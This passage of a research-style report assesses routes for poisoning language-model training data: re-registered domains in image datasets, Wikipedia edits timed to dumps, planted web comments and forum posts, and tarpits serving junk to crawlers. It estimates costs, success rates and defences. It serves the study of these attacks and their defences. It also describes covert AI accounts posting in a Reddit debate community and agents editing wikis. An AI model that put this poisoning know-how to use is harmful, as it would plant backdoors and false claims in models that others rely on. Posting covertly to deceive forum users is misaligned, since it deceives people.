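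Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. They looked for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In CC-3M, they found a reseller's domain that returned an advertisement for every image request. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed at least slightly by August 2022, too many to inspect. They checked a few thousand of the domains involved and saw nothing malicious. That sample could have missed a small campaign, and the LAION search doesn't cover anything after August 2022.

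### Hash checks and what they cost

The main defence is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the exact contents of a file. The curator computes a hash for each image and publishes it beside the image's web address. Anyone who downloads the image later computes the hash again and discards the image if the two hashes differ. In practice, an attacker cannot make a different file with the same hash. Official guidance on securing AI data recommends such checks.

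The hash check also rejects images with harmless changes. If a website resizes a picture, crops it or saves it in another format, the hash no longer matches. Carlini and colleagues downloaded CC-3M again in 2023 and compared it with the original images from 2018. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who required a match would have lost the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless. COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, but attackers can craft malicious images that still match.

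A hash also reveals only changes made after the curator downloaded the image. LAION-400M's original image files no longer existed when Carlini and colleagues did their study, so its hashes presumably come from a later download. Any image that someone had swapped before that download would still match its hash.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets added hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B (LAION-2B-en, LAION-2B-multi and LAION-1B-nolang). The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. LAION-400M's maintainers made its hashes optional too, "because many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one", Carlini and colleagues wrote. Optional checks may do little good, since FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, but only one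 of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

The 2024 list of adopters overstates the protection in use. LAION had withdrawn LAION-5B in December 2023, after a researcher found that it linked to child sexual abuse material, so half the list consists of parts of a withdrawn dataset. LAION replaced it with a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. DataComp does list a hash for every image, with the note "Safeguard for data poisoning". The three newer datasets in Carlini and colleagues' table came out without hashes, although the paper was already public.

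The conference reviewers who accepted the paper objected that the attack works only where standard protections are missing, and so exposes no flaw in them. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these protections. DataComp is a counterexample, but the reply is otherwise persuasive. Many developers will skip a check that shrinks their dataset by two-thirds, even if it works well.

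### Text corpora and new crawls

Most text corpora are not vulnerable to split-view poisoning because they store the text of each page. Once Common Crawl has captured a page, someone who later buys the domain cannot alter that copy and can only try to get text into later crawls.

A re-registered domain may have an advantage over a new one, because Common Crawl favours well-linked domains and links to a site often remain after it shuts down. The advantage probably fades as other sites remove their links. Common Crawl's October 2026 map of links between sites used only the crawls from August to October, so a deleted link should disappear from later maps within months.

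A crawler may be unable to tell that a domain has a new owner. Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues (2026) note in *Echoes of the Past* that internet users generally cannot see when a domain changes owner, and they built a system to detect malicious re-registered domains in company networks. Infoblox detects re-registrations by looking for a new creation date on a domain it has seen before. Corpus builders could use the same signal to choose pages to check more closely, although many national registries do not publish creation dates.

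No one appears to have published how many re-registered domains are in training corpora or how often crawlers collect them. The nearest substitute is the share of all registered domains that crawlers collect. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) compared Common Crawl's July to September 2026 crawls with national registries. The crawls included 13 percent of registered domains in Germany's .de, 18 percent in Hungary's .hu, 23 percent in the Czech Republic's .cz and 24 percent in Slovakia's .sk. The rate might be higher for lapsed domains with many surviving links and lower for obscure ones. The text would still have to pass the filters, which mostly evaluate the page itself, so a domain's old reputation would help little at that stage.

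Expired domains with existing traffic and links cost far more than the cheap ones in Carlini and colleagues' estimate, which were useful because a dataset listed them, whether or not anyone still visited them. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* reports Infoblox's estimate that one malware operator, which controls more than 10,000 domains, spent over $7 million on expired names, or roughly $700 each. That buyer wanted visitors and search ranking, so the price is only a loose guide to what it would cost to place content in a text corpus.

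### Abandoned account names

Dataset-sharing sites have a similar weakness. On Hugging Face, the address of a model or dataset begins with the name of the account that published it. If the owner renames or deletes the account, someone else may be able to register the old name and publish different files at the old address. Any program that still uses the address will fetch the new files.

Legit Security's *Tens of thousands of developers were potentially impacted* (2023) describes tens of renamed Hugging Face accounts that were open to takeover. One account's models had been downloaded more than 250,000 times in total. According to The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking*, Hugging Face told Legit Security that it automatically retired the old names of its most popular models and datasets. But this account's old name remained available until Legit Security reported it and Hugging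 Face blocked it manually.

Deleted accounts still posed the same problem two years later. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) registered abandoned account names and showed that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services would deploy the models they uploaded. After their report, Google began scanning daily for models whose original account had disappeared.

Both teams demonstrated the takeover with models. Legit Security considers datasets equally exposed, but neither team reported a case of poisoned training data. Developers can protect themselves by specifying the exact version of the files they want, so that the download fails if someone has replaced the files. This should cause fewer false alarms than hash checks on web images, because a website redesign can change the images but not the files in a fixed version.

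### Estimates for this route

The entries for labour and delay are rough judgements, not measurements.

| | Images in a dataset of addresses | Text in a new crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Cash cost | $60 a year for 0.01% of LAION-400M and about $1,000 for 0.05%, at 2022–23 prices | A registration fee for an ordinary lapsed name, perhaps hundreds of dollars for one with a reputation |
| Labour | Days | Weeks, mostly for writing the text |
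| Chance of inclusion | High if the person downloading skips hash checks, close to zero if they use hashes from before the swap | Unknown; 13–24% of all domains in four countries reach Common Crawl in a three-month period, before filtering |
| Delay | Until someone next downloads the dataset and trains a model, which may never happen | Several months to years |
| Quality of evidence | Good on access and cost but dated; one experiment on a model; no known attack | Weak, and mostly inferred from how crawlers choose pages |

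## Wikipedia edits timed to data dumps

Almost anyone can change a Wikipedia article, but volunteer editors usually undo a bad edit soon afterwards. The edit can still reach training data if someone copies the article before then. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning poisoning" for editing a crowd-written site shortly before a scheduled copy, so that the copy keeps an edit that editors later reverse.

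### Why a reversed edit can survive

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, regularly publishes complete copies of its wikis, known as dumps. In its rules, the foundation tells developers to download these instead of crawling the live site. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, got more than 75 percent of its training words from English Wikipedia, and its creators advised anyone reproducing their work to download the latest dump.

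A dump does not change after publication. If an article contains a false sentence when it is copied into the dump, everyone who trains on that dump gets the sentence, even if editors removed it from the live page within ten minutes. The sentence can enter new training sets for years, since developers may use old dumps, as Olmo 3's did.

When Carlini and colleagues did their study, Wikimedia copied English Wikipedia twice a month, and editors took about 2.5 hours on average to reverse vandalism. At those rates, vandalism made at a random moment had roughly a 0.7 percent chance of appearing in the next copy. A public schedule improves the odds because a vandal can make the edit shortly before the copy.

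A vandal who knew the day of a dump would also need to predict when the copying would reach a particular article. The copying took nearly 24 hours and reached articles at different times, so a dump could include an afternoon edit to one article but miss a morning edit to another.

### How much of Wikipedia a vandal could have altered

The dumps do not record when the dump job copied each article. Carlini and colleagues estimated the times by comparing Wikipedia's public edit history with the text in the dump. The job must have copied an article after the last edit the dump contains and before the first edit it lacks. Because the job worked through articles in a regular order, edits to other articles narrowed the range further. The estimates were at most 27 minutes off, on average.

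That figure applies to copies already made. The job's pace changed little from one dump to the next, so the researchers could also forecast the next dump, which usually added about 30 minutes of error. They summed the two errors and concluded that a vandal could typically predict the time of a copy to within an hour.

The researchers then needed to know how long bad edits last. They considered it unethical to vandalise articles and time the repairs, so they studied edits other people had made between January 2021 and June 2022. They searched for the comments editors typically leave when they undo an edit, and assumed each one referred to the edit immediately before it. About half of the reversed edits lasted less than five minutes, 32 percent more than an hour, and about 10 percent more than a day. The method understates the delay when the bad edit was an earlier one, and it leaves out bad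 edits that nobody reversed.

Combining the two measurements, Carlini and colleagues estimated that a vandal could have altered 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles in a dump. At that rate, if someone made one well-timed edit to every article, about one edit in fifteen would get into the dump. The rate is well below 32 percent because the researchers counted an edit as successful only if it was made before the earliest time the job could have copied the article and was still there at the latest possible time.

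The estimate assumes that nobody stops the vandal. In practice, Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts, so no one could alter 6.5 percent of the encyclopedia this way. The researchers also chose the best timing in hindsight, which raises the figure a little. But they allowed only one attempt per article, and a vandal targeting a few articles could try repeatedly.

A campaign of realistic size would still be conspicuous. If about one edit in fifteen succeeded, getting 250 altered articles into one dump would take about 3,850 edits in roughly a day. If the insertions were as long as the planted documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, each would add more than a thousand words, much of it gibberish. The reversal times come from ordinary, scattered vandalism, and editors would probably react much faster to thousands of similar insertions.

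### Why smaller editions looked more exposed

Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for 35 other languages. In 22 of them, the estimated success rate was higher than in English. The rates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent.

The researchers mainly attribute the higher rates on smaller wikis to the dumps rather than to a shortage of editors. A smaller wiki takes less time to copy and changes less between dumps, which makes the timing easier to predict. Some large editions, such as Spanish and Italian, had rates close to the English one. The low rates for some small editions, including Slovak and Slovenian, may be misleading. Those wikis have so few edits that the researchers could not date the copies precisely, and their strict method gives a low estimate when the timing is uncertain.

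Developers also tend to rely more on Wikipedia for languages with less other text available. Multilingual BERT was trained entirely on Wikipedia, in 104 languages.

### Defences

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the dumps. One was to copy articles in random order over a longer period. If the job took 24 hours, an edit that lasted 2.5 hours would miss the copy 89.5 percent of the time and be included the other 10.5 percent. It is fairer to compare that 10.5 percent with the 32 percent of reversed edits that last more than an hour than with the existing 6.5 percent, which comes from much stricter assumptions. Random order would help less against someone who used several accounts to keep restoring the same edit.

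The other proposal was to hold each dump for a day and apply corrections made in that time, but only those from trusted editors, since a vandal could otherwise use the wait to delete good text. Editors reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so the delay could cut the vandalism in a dump to a fifth of its usual level. This seems the better defence because it does not depend on keeping the timing secret, and a day's delay hardly matters to a developer whose model will take months to train.

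Wikipedia's ordinary safeguards also help. Administrators can restrict who may edit an article at high risk of vandalism, such as one about a politician or athlete in the news. According to Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial data service, each language edition sets its own rules, so an article protected in one language may be open in another. Wikipedia also asks search engines not to list a new article for its first 90 days unless an experienced editor has reviewed it.

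### What Wikimedia has changed

Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before Carlini and colleagues published. The foundation has since rebuilt much of its dump system, apparently for other reasons. An early planning task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker, lists the aims as less maintenance work and a 50 percent cut in the time it takes to produce the monthly dump. It does not mention poisoning. The faster dumps could even make edits easier to time if shorter jobs are more predictable, as they were in the smaller languages.

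In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation stopped producing mid-month dumps (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). Users found out when the run due on 20 January failed to start. A vandal now has half as many dumps to target, but any given developer is more likely to use each one.

The foundation also began publishing files from the new system and marked some of the old ones as deprecated. But the old system still produces the file with the current text of articles, which is the obvious choice for a training corpus. An engineer wrote that there was no plan to remove that file, so the weakness that Carlini and colleagues found may remain in it.

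The new system could make their second defence easier to adopt. It draws on a table of every revision of every page, which Wikimedia updates daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Consider renaming columns and/or table to abide by the data modeling guidelines*. An export could use the latest version of each article that had stayed live for at least a day. Developers can already do something similar with the full revision history, but it is a much larger download than the current text.

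### Live feeds and private copying dates

Large companies can now bypass the monthly dumps. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Enterprise-grade APIs for Search Engines, LLMs, Deep Learning & more* advertises daily and hourly copies and a real-time service. Some of this is free, and Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* links to regularly updated copies that require only a free account. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among its partners. It describes them as using the data in their applications, which could mean search and live answers as well as training.

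A developer that updates its copy of Wikipedia through a live feed receives vandalism within moments, along with any edits that reverse it. The copy will still contain whatever vandalism is on Wikipedia when the developer stops updating it. Unlike the dump schedule, that date is usually private, so an outsider cannot time an edit to it and has roughly the same odds as with random timing.

Developers can also screen out edits that are likely to be reversed. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* describes a score that estimates this likelihood for each edit, so that a customer can take the new version or wait for the next one. The feed also marks new articles that no one has reviewed. These signals help only if the customer uses them, and a strict cut-off would probably reject some good edits. In one of the company's examples, an editor with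 1,632 edits tried to simplify a table cell in the article on the 2024 Olympics, and the model gave the edit a 72 percent chance of reversal.

### How much Wikipedia matters to a model

Graf and colleagues point out that Wikipedia provides only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, and argue that research on poisoning has paid it too much attention. They estimate that planted web comments could reach about twice as many documents as Wikipedia contains.

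A small share is weak protection if a backdoor needs only a few hundred documents, because Wikipedia has millions of articles. It protects better against aims that need a lot of text. The main agent experiment planted 100 million tokens, which would be roughly 4 percent of the text that Olmo 3 took from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, too much for anyone to insert unnoticed.

Some developers also give Wikipedia extra weight in training. The research group EleutherAI repeated it several times in its corpus, the Pile, though it still made up only 1.5 percent of the total. Wikimedia Enterprise, which has a commercial interest in the practice, advises model makers to do the same. Repetition would give a model several chances to learn from each surviving edit.

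Wikipedia can also influence which other text is chosen for training. For its first Llama model, Meta used a classifier that favoured web pages resembling those that Wikipedia cites. Lasting changes to what Wikipedia cites, including links to propaganda sites, are a more plausible concern than brief vandalism of a few articles, which would hardly affect a classifier that learns from a very large sample.

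### Edits that editors accept

An edit that Wikipedia's editors accept does not need to be timed, because it appears in every later dump and feed. Saving articles in random order or adding a day's delay will not remove it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their defences cannot stop changes that look valid to a human reviewer.

Making an edit that lasts is harder than timed vandalism, because other editors can challenge it at any time. They judge a claim by "verifiability, not truth", as Wikimedia Enterprise puts it, so a false statement with a respectable source may last. They would remove a string of gibberish after a trigger phrase, so timed vandalism is better suited to crude backdoors of that kind. Lasting edits are better suited to false claims and favourable descriptions of a company or politician. The experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the effects of such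 claims and descriptions survive post-training.

Interest in lasting manipulation is real. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors, ran the headline "Global powers see Wikipedia as fundamental target for manipulation". How well editors resist is less clear. Formisano, Hine and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial governance under pressure*, note that few studies have examined how Wikipedia's editors respond during politically sensitive periods. They studied US politicians' pages around the 2024 election and annotated more than 1,700 edits by hand. But research on reversals mainly shows what editors catch, and the false edits they miss matter more here.

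AI agents could reduce the work of writing plausible edits. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis (Januschewsky, *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, 2026). The foundation also complained of an attack on a note-taking tool and millions of requests to its servers. None of this is evidence of an attempt to alter training data, but editors may have to review far more machine-written changes.

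### Estimates for this route

The entries for labour and delay are rough judgements. The success rates for timed edits are based on data from 2021 and 2022 and do not account for blocks or editing limits.

| | Brief vandalism timed to a dump | Edit that editors accept |
|---|---|---|
| Cash cost | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, unless the planter pays a writer |
| Labour | Days for a few articles; thousands of edits to place 250 documents | Hours per article, plus any disputes with other editors |
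| Chance of inclusion | About 6.5% per edit in English and 0.95–25.3% in other languages, if the developer uses that dump | High if the edit lasts and the developer uses Wikipedia; the chance of lasting is unknown |
| Delay | Up to a month until the next dump, then months to years | Months to years |
| Quality of evidence | Good on timing but dated; no test edits, no model trained on the result and no known attack | Weak; no good measure of how many false edits last |

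## Comments and forum posts

Many websites let visitors add text under a blog post, a news story or a question. Far fewer people check most of these pages than check Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment planted on such a page would reach a training corpus. They used saved copies of pages and their own test sites, because posting on live sites could have harmed those sites.

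### From a comment box to a corpus

The researchers sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and searched their code for signs of a comment system, which they found on 3.4 percent of pages. On those pages, they replaced existing comments with planted question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They then extracted the text with Resiliparse, the tool that Dolma 3's builders used. The planted text survived extraction in 71.9 percent of cases, and 5.5 percent of the pages that still contained it passed the Dolma 3 filters.

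Multiplied together, the three rates give an inclusion probability of about 0.13 percent, though the paper's introduction says 0.15 percent. At 0.13 percent, someone who wanted 250 documents in the corpus would have to try about 186,000 randomly chosen pages from the crawl:

| Stage | Share that gets through | Left from 186,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment system | 3.4% | 6,320 |
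| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 4,550 |
| Page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 1,310 |
| Page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 530 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 250 |

Most of those attempts fail because the page has no comment system. A planter who tried only pages with one, and succeeded every time, would need about 6,300 comments.

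The comment's content has little to do with the losses after that point. The original comments on these pages passed the filters 7.2 percent of the time, which Graf and colleagues did not consider significantly different from 5.5 percent. The filters evaluate whole pages, so a Portuguese page is removed from an English corpus regardless of its comments. If the planter used only English pages, roughly 2,600 comments might be enough.

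The researchers also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier ones had survived, but this did not significantly improve survival. However, the quality classifier did not filter out false claims, and it passed one comment saying that gravity does not exist in Australia.

### What the estimate leaves out

The 3.4 percent figure counts pages that have a comment system, and many of those would not let a stranger post. In an appendix, Graf and colleagues list 372,883 pages with comment systems, and 84,429 of them (23 percent) accepted comments from people without an account. If that share also held in the main sample, someone planting content without an account would have to try about 820,000 random pages. The 3.4 percent is itself uncertain because it is hard to reconcile with the appendix, which has about 60 times as many comment pages as the main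 sample but draws on half as many archive files.

The estimate also does not account for spam filters or moderators. The researchers tested posting only on their own installations of WordPress, which runs 85 percent of the comment pages in the appendix, and they used its default settings. They acknowledge that real sites may have protections that are not visible in a page's code. If those protections blocked nine in ten comments, a planter would have to submit 63,000 to get 6,300 published.

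A moderator who deletes a planted comment after a crawler has copied the page may still keep it out of training. Dolma 3 keeps the latest of several near copies, so a clean version from a later crawl will usually replace the one with the comment. But when the comment is new and nobody has deleted it, the same rule favors the version with the comment over older, clean ones.

The estimate also leaves out the final sampling, in which only about a third of the documents in Dolma 3's pool of web pages went into the training mix. The quality test that Graf and colleagues applied already accounts for some of that loss, so the number of attempts needed might rise by up to a factor of three. But *Olmo 3* reports that its builders repeated the highest-scoring web text up to seven times, and a comment on one of those pages would be repeated with it.

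Other developers' pipelines could give quite different results. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) applied the same filters to text from three popular extraction tools, including Resiliparse and the one behind FineWeb. Of the pages that survived, 61 percent did so with only one of the tools. The paper recommends combining the outputs, which increased usable text by up to 71 percent. Doing so would probably also let in more planted comments. Filters vary between developers too, and the large labs publish no survival rates for theirs.

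Finally, 250 may be too low a target for comments this short. Matching the amount of text in Souly and colleagues' experiment would take about 8,400. To reach that number, a planter would have to place about 212,000 comments instead of 6,300, which would be much more conspicuous.

### What rewriting removes and keeps

Graf and colleagues measured how well planted comments survive when a developer has a model rewrite web text. For each kind of attack, they took at least 257 pages that had already passed every filter and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase them one paragraph at a time in the style of Wikipedia.

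| Planted text | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger: the trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger: the answer | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting interferes with backdoors because a backdoor needs the trigger and the response to appear together. The paraphrase usually kept the harmful answer but dropped the odd trigger string in front of it, and the answer alone cannot teach a model to respond to that string. The researchers did not test whether such answers do other harm in training.

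If a developer trained only on rewritten text, an outsider would need to place about 530,000 comments to get 250 examples of the gibberish backdoor into the corpus. Getting in as many examples of claims about a company would take about 9,700 comments, but instruction tuning mostly erased such claims from the models that Graf and colleagues trained.

### Why advertisements fail

Online advertisements also put an outsider's words on other people's pages, but the crawler captures almost none of them. Using the same method, Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found that 92.9 percent were empty placeholders for a script to fill. Another 0.15 percent held image banners, and the researchers could not classify the rest. They found no text advertisements.

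Using a crawler that runs scripts hardly changes the result. When the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser, most of the advertising slots filled. But 75.9 percent of the advertising units were frames from another site, and browsers keep their contents separate from the page's text. Only 5.6 percent put text into the page itself, and none of that text came from an advertiser. About two-thirds of it was topic links that Google generates when no advertisement fills the slot, and the rest was stray program code.

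Buying more advertisements would not help, since the chance that Common Crawl captures one is effectively zero. The same would be true of comments loaded by script. The finding does not apply to sponsored articles, which are part of the page's ordinary text. The researchers left them out because a publisher approves each one, which makes them hard to place in bulk.

### How forum text reaches labs

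On a forum, users' posts are the main content, so developers have more reason to collect them. Reddit was for years the easiest large forum to copy. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020) describes a public archive of 5.6 billion comments and 652 million posts from 2005 to 2019, along with their vote scores. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, has long published copies of its posts. Like a Wikipedia dump, such a copy keeps whatever was still online when the copy was made.

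*What Makes Programmers Laugh?* (2024) notes that Pushshift saved Reddit posts very soon after they appeared and seldom updated their votes, so the paper's researchers had to collect current scores from Reddit. An archive like that can hold spam that moderators removed an hour later, and its scores may poorly reflect what readers eventually thought.

Reddit has licensed its users' posts to Google, OpenAI and others (Fortune, 2025), and Google reportedly pays $60 million a year (The Decoder). These deals may not last. Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026) reported in July that Reddit was debating whether to renew the Google licence. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reported that Reddit's shares fell 21 percent in August after its quarterly results included no new AI licences.

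Whether an AI company licenses Reddit's data matters to someone planting content mainly because of deletions. Licensed buyers connect to a service that reports which posts have been removed from Reddit, so they can drop a planted post that moderators caught late. A company that scrapes the site gets no such notice. The notice does not help if a model has already trained on the post.

Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company had trained on users' posts without permission, which Anthropic disputes. A federal judge has since rejected Anthropic's attempt to keep the case in federal court (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). Reddit has also sued Perplexity and the scraping company SerpApi, alleging that they took Reddit posts from Google's search results, and that suit can proceed (MediaPost, 2026, *Reddit Can Proceed With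 Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi*). Neither ruling determined what data any model was trained on.

Forum posts can also reach a model in altered form. For Olmo 3's second pretraining stage, the developers chose academic communities on Reddit and had GPT-4o-mini turn posts and their replies into multiple-choice questions. *Olmo 3* reports that the 101 million resulting documents made up 5.9 percent of that stage's 100 billion tokens. This conversion would probably remove gibberish, but a confident false answer might remain and could even become the option marked correct. Nobody appears to have tested this.

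### What moderators and votes remove

u/ailewu of Reddit's safety policy team reports in *Sharing our latest Transparency Report and Rule 1 Updates* that users wrote 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025. Volunteer moderators and company staff remove posts, and they are probably more likely to catch a planted one the more it resembles ordinary spam.

Volunteer moderators automate routine work with AutoModerator, a program that each community can configure. They can use it to hold back posts from accounts that are new or have low scores, so anyone trying to plant content must first spend time building up accounts. Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) count more than 600 million comments by AutoModerator since 2015 in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*. Its output is now ten times that of all the other bots they studied.

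Reddit also looks for spam across the whole site. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* gives the company's figures for 2026: each day its systems catch about 25,000 posts and comments and cancel nearly 2 million fake votes, and they screen accounts from creation. Reddit receives about 12 million posts and comments a day, so the systems catch around 0.2 percent of them, but nobody outside the company can tell how much spam they miss.

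Corpus builders can also filter by votes. An earlier version of the Allen Institute's corpus, described in *Dolma* (2024), excluded Reddit comments with fewer than three votes. It also excluded comments under 500 characters, posts that moderators had removed, and everything from 26,123 banned or adult communities. The length requirement would have excluded the comments that Graf and colleagues simulated.

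The Dolma paper explains that low scores tend to go with comments deep in a thread or in heated arguments. The vote rule was not meant to catch manipulation. Someone willing to fake votes can easily get three, and cancelling the fake votes helps only if it happens before a developer copies the score. The quality rules did not include account age, so it affected the corpus only through what moderators had already removed.

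### Measurements of coordinated posting

In the best-documented case of covert posting, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 AI accounts in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate community, between November 2024 and March 2025. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the 1,532 comments that these accounts posted. The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, when the researchers wrote to them.

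The experiment studied persuasion, not training data, but it shows that a small group can get 1,500 comments past the members and moderators of a busy forum in four months. It is unknown how many of those comments later reached a training corpus.

Companies have done something similar for profit. Mashable's *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem* (2026) reports that moderators of r/biohackers, a community interested in supplements and do-it-yourself biology, found that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments had been systematically seeding it with posts. The moderators then restricted those topics. The article describes such campaigns as attempts to manipulate chatbots. They can work through live search even if the posts never enter training data, as in the Reddit campaigns that changed search summaries.

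It is hard to say how common covert posting is. Sun and colleagues compiled a dataset of 3,389 bot accounts that Reddit users had identified and voted on, and found that the number of active ones had been falling since early 2022. They argue that moderation and voting make covert bots a smaller problem on Reddit than elsewhere. But they acknowledge that malicious bots may delete their accounts before collecting the ten votes needed to enter the dataset, so their data can't show whether this is true.

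Detection software has not settled the matter either. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) scored 223,775 comments with two programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. It found that machine-written comments had not increased faster since ChatGPT's release in communities where people ask for information than in others. The comparison would miss an equal increase in both groups, or a few hundred planted comments. PPC Land reports that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, has said automated posts are getting harder to tell from human ones.

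### Defences

Graf and colleagues propose that developers either remove comments before filtering a page or filter them separately. This addresses the main weakness in current pipelines, where a planted comment gets the score of the article above it. Trafilatura, the extraction tool behind FineWeb, already has a setting to keep or drop comments, and keeps them by default.

Developers disagree about whether to keep comments, and the answer probably depends on the page. *Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs* (2025) instructs a language model to leave them out. *ReScraper* (2026) counts them as main content on forums and question-and-answer pages, where removing them would leave little text. Developers also have a reason to want forum text. In a small trial for Olmo 3, questions made from Reddit posts raised scores on one group of knowledge tests by more than 2 points.

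A second proposal is to give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. If the figures of 3.4 and 23 percent are roughly right, such pages make up less than 1 percent of a crawl, so a developer would lose little by discounting them. This would not address forums that require accounts, and the Zurich researchers were able to use 34 accounts.

The third proposal is to compare successive crawls of a page and treat newly added user text as riskier. Genuine comments are also new when they are first crawled, so this would flag many harmless pages. Common Crawl also revisits static pages less and less often, so there may be no recent copy to compare. A developer could instead keep only comments that still appear in a later crawl. That would give moderators time to remove planted text, as a one-day delay would for Wikipedia dumps, but planted text that nobody notices would still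 get through. Graf and colleagues did not test any of their proposals.

Site owners can reduce the number of pages open to outsiders' posts by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post, and screening for repetitive comments. WordPress is so widely used that a change to its default settings could close many comment forms at once.

### Estimates for this route

The entries for cost, labour and delay are rough judgements. The inclusion rates for web comments come from a simulation with one corpus's filters.

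| | Comment on an ordinary web page | Post on a large forum |
|---|---|---|
| Cash cost | Almost nothing per comment; no published price for a campaign of thousands | Almost nothing for a few posts; more if the planter buys accounts or votes |
| Labour | Weeks for thousands of comments, even with automation | Hours for a few posts; months for hundreds, including time to build up accounts |
| Chance of inclusion | About 0.13% per random page, or 4% per comment placed, before moderation and final sampling | Unknown; depends on moderation, votes and whether the developer has a licence or a scraped copy |
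| Delay | Several months to years | Several months to years |
| Quality of evidence | Good on extraction and filtering in one pipeline; no live test and no known attack on training data | Good evidence that covert posting happens; almost none on how much of it reaches training |

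## Anti-scraping tools that serve false text to crawlers

Website owners can show crawlers any text without a moderator's approval. Some use tools that send AI companies' crawlers generated pages instead of the real ones. One kind of tool, called a tarpit, gives a crawler an endless supply of linked pages, mainly to keep it occupied. The other kind, a data-poisoning service, supplies text and code that read normally but contain errors meant to damage any model trained on them.

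### The site owners' complaint

Search engines also copy pages, but they send readers back to the sites far more often than AI companies' crawlers do. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites mid-2025 figures from Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the web's traffic, showing that Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, compared with 1,700 for OpenAI's crawler and 73,000 for Anthropic's. AI crawlers can also put a heavy load on sites. Anthropic's crawler requested pages from the repair company iFixit more than a million times in one day, according to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*.

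*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) notes that some crawlers ignore robots.txt, the file where site owners list their rules for crawlers. LWN, a news site about Linux, has found that most of the bots try to look like ordinary readers and that limiting how often each IP address can request pages does little to stop them.

### Nepenthes and Iocaine

A pseudonymous programmer called Aaron B released the tarpit Nepenthes in January 2025. Each page it generates has dozens of links, all leading to more generated pages, and it is designed to serve them slowly. The owner can also fill the pages with "Markov-babble", text from a generator that chooses each word according to what followed the previous words in some source text. A few words in a row sound plausible, but the page as a whole makes no sense. The hope stated on the project's website, as quoted in OSNews' *Nepenthes*,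 is that the babble will hasten "model collapse", a decline in quality that can occur when models train on machine-made text.

Aaron B told 404 Media that stories like iFixit's had prompted him to release the tool, which he also called "sort of an art work" made in anger at how the internet was developing. The project's website describes a defensive use, filling a crawler's queue with junk so that it is less likely to reach the real pages, and an offensive use, trying to waste AI companies' computing power and storage.

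Iocaine, which Gergely Nagy released the same month, takes its idea from Nepenthes. According to the documentation for version 1.1.0, a crawler has to follow a link to enter Nepenthes's maze, whereas Iocaine works with software in front of the whole site that sends AI crawlers to the garbage and everyone else to the real pages. Generating the garbage takes about as many resources as serving a stored file, according to the documentation for a later version. The maze also helps to expose disguised scrapers, because only a visitor that has been inside would have its addresses. Nagy's main aim is to reduce the load on servers, but the same page ends with a call to "make AI poisoning the norm".

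A person claiming to run an AI company wrote on the forum Hacker News that crawlers could easily avoid such a trap. Aaron B replied that several million lines of access logs showed otherwise, even for Google. A controlled test partly supports Aaron B. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a simple crawler on their own copy of Iocaine and on an ordinary site with similar pages. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests, but it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit in the Iocaine maze when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests. However, a crawler with a limit on pages per site would escape, and one that gets stuck may still discard everything it collects in the maze.

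### Poison Fountain

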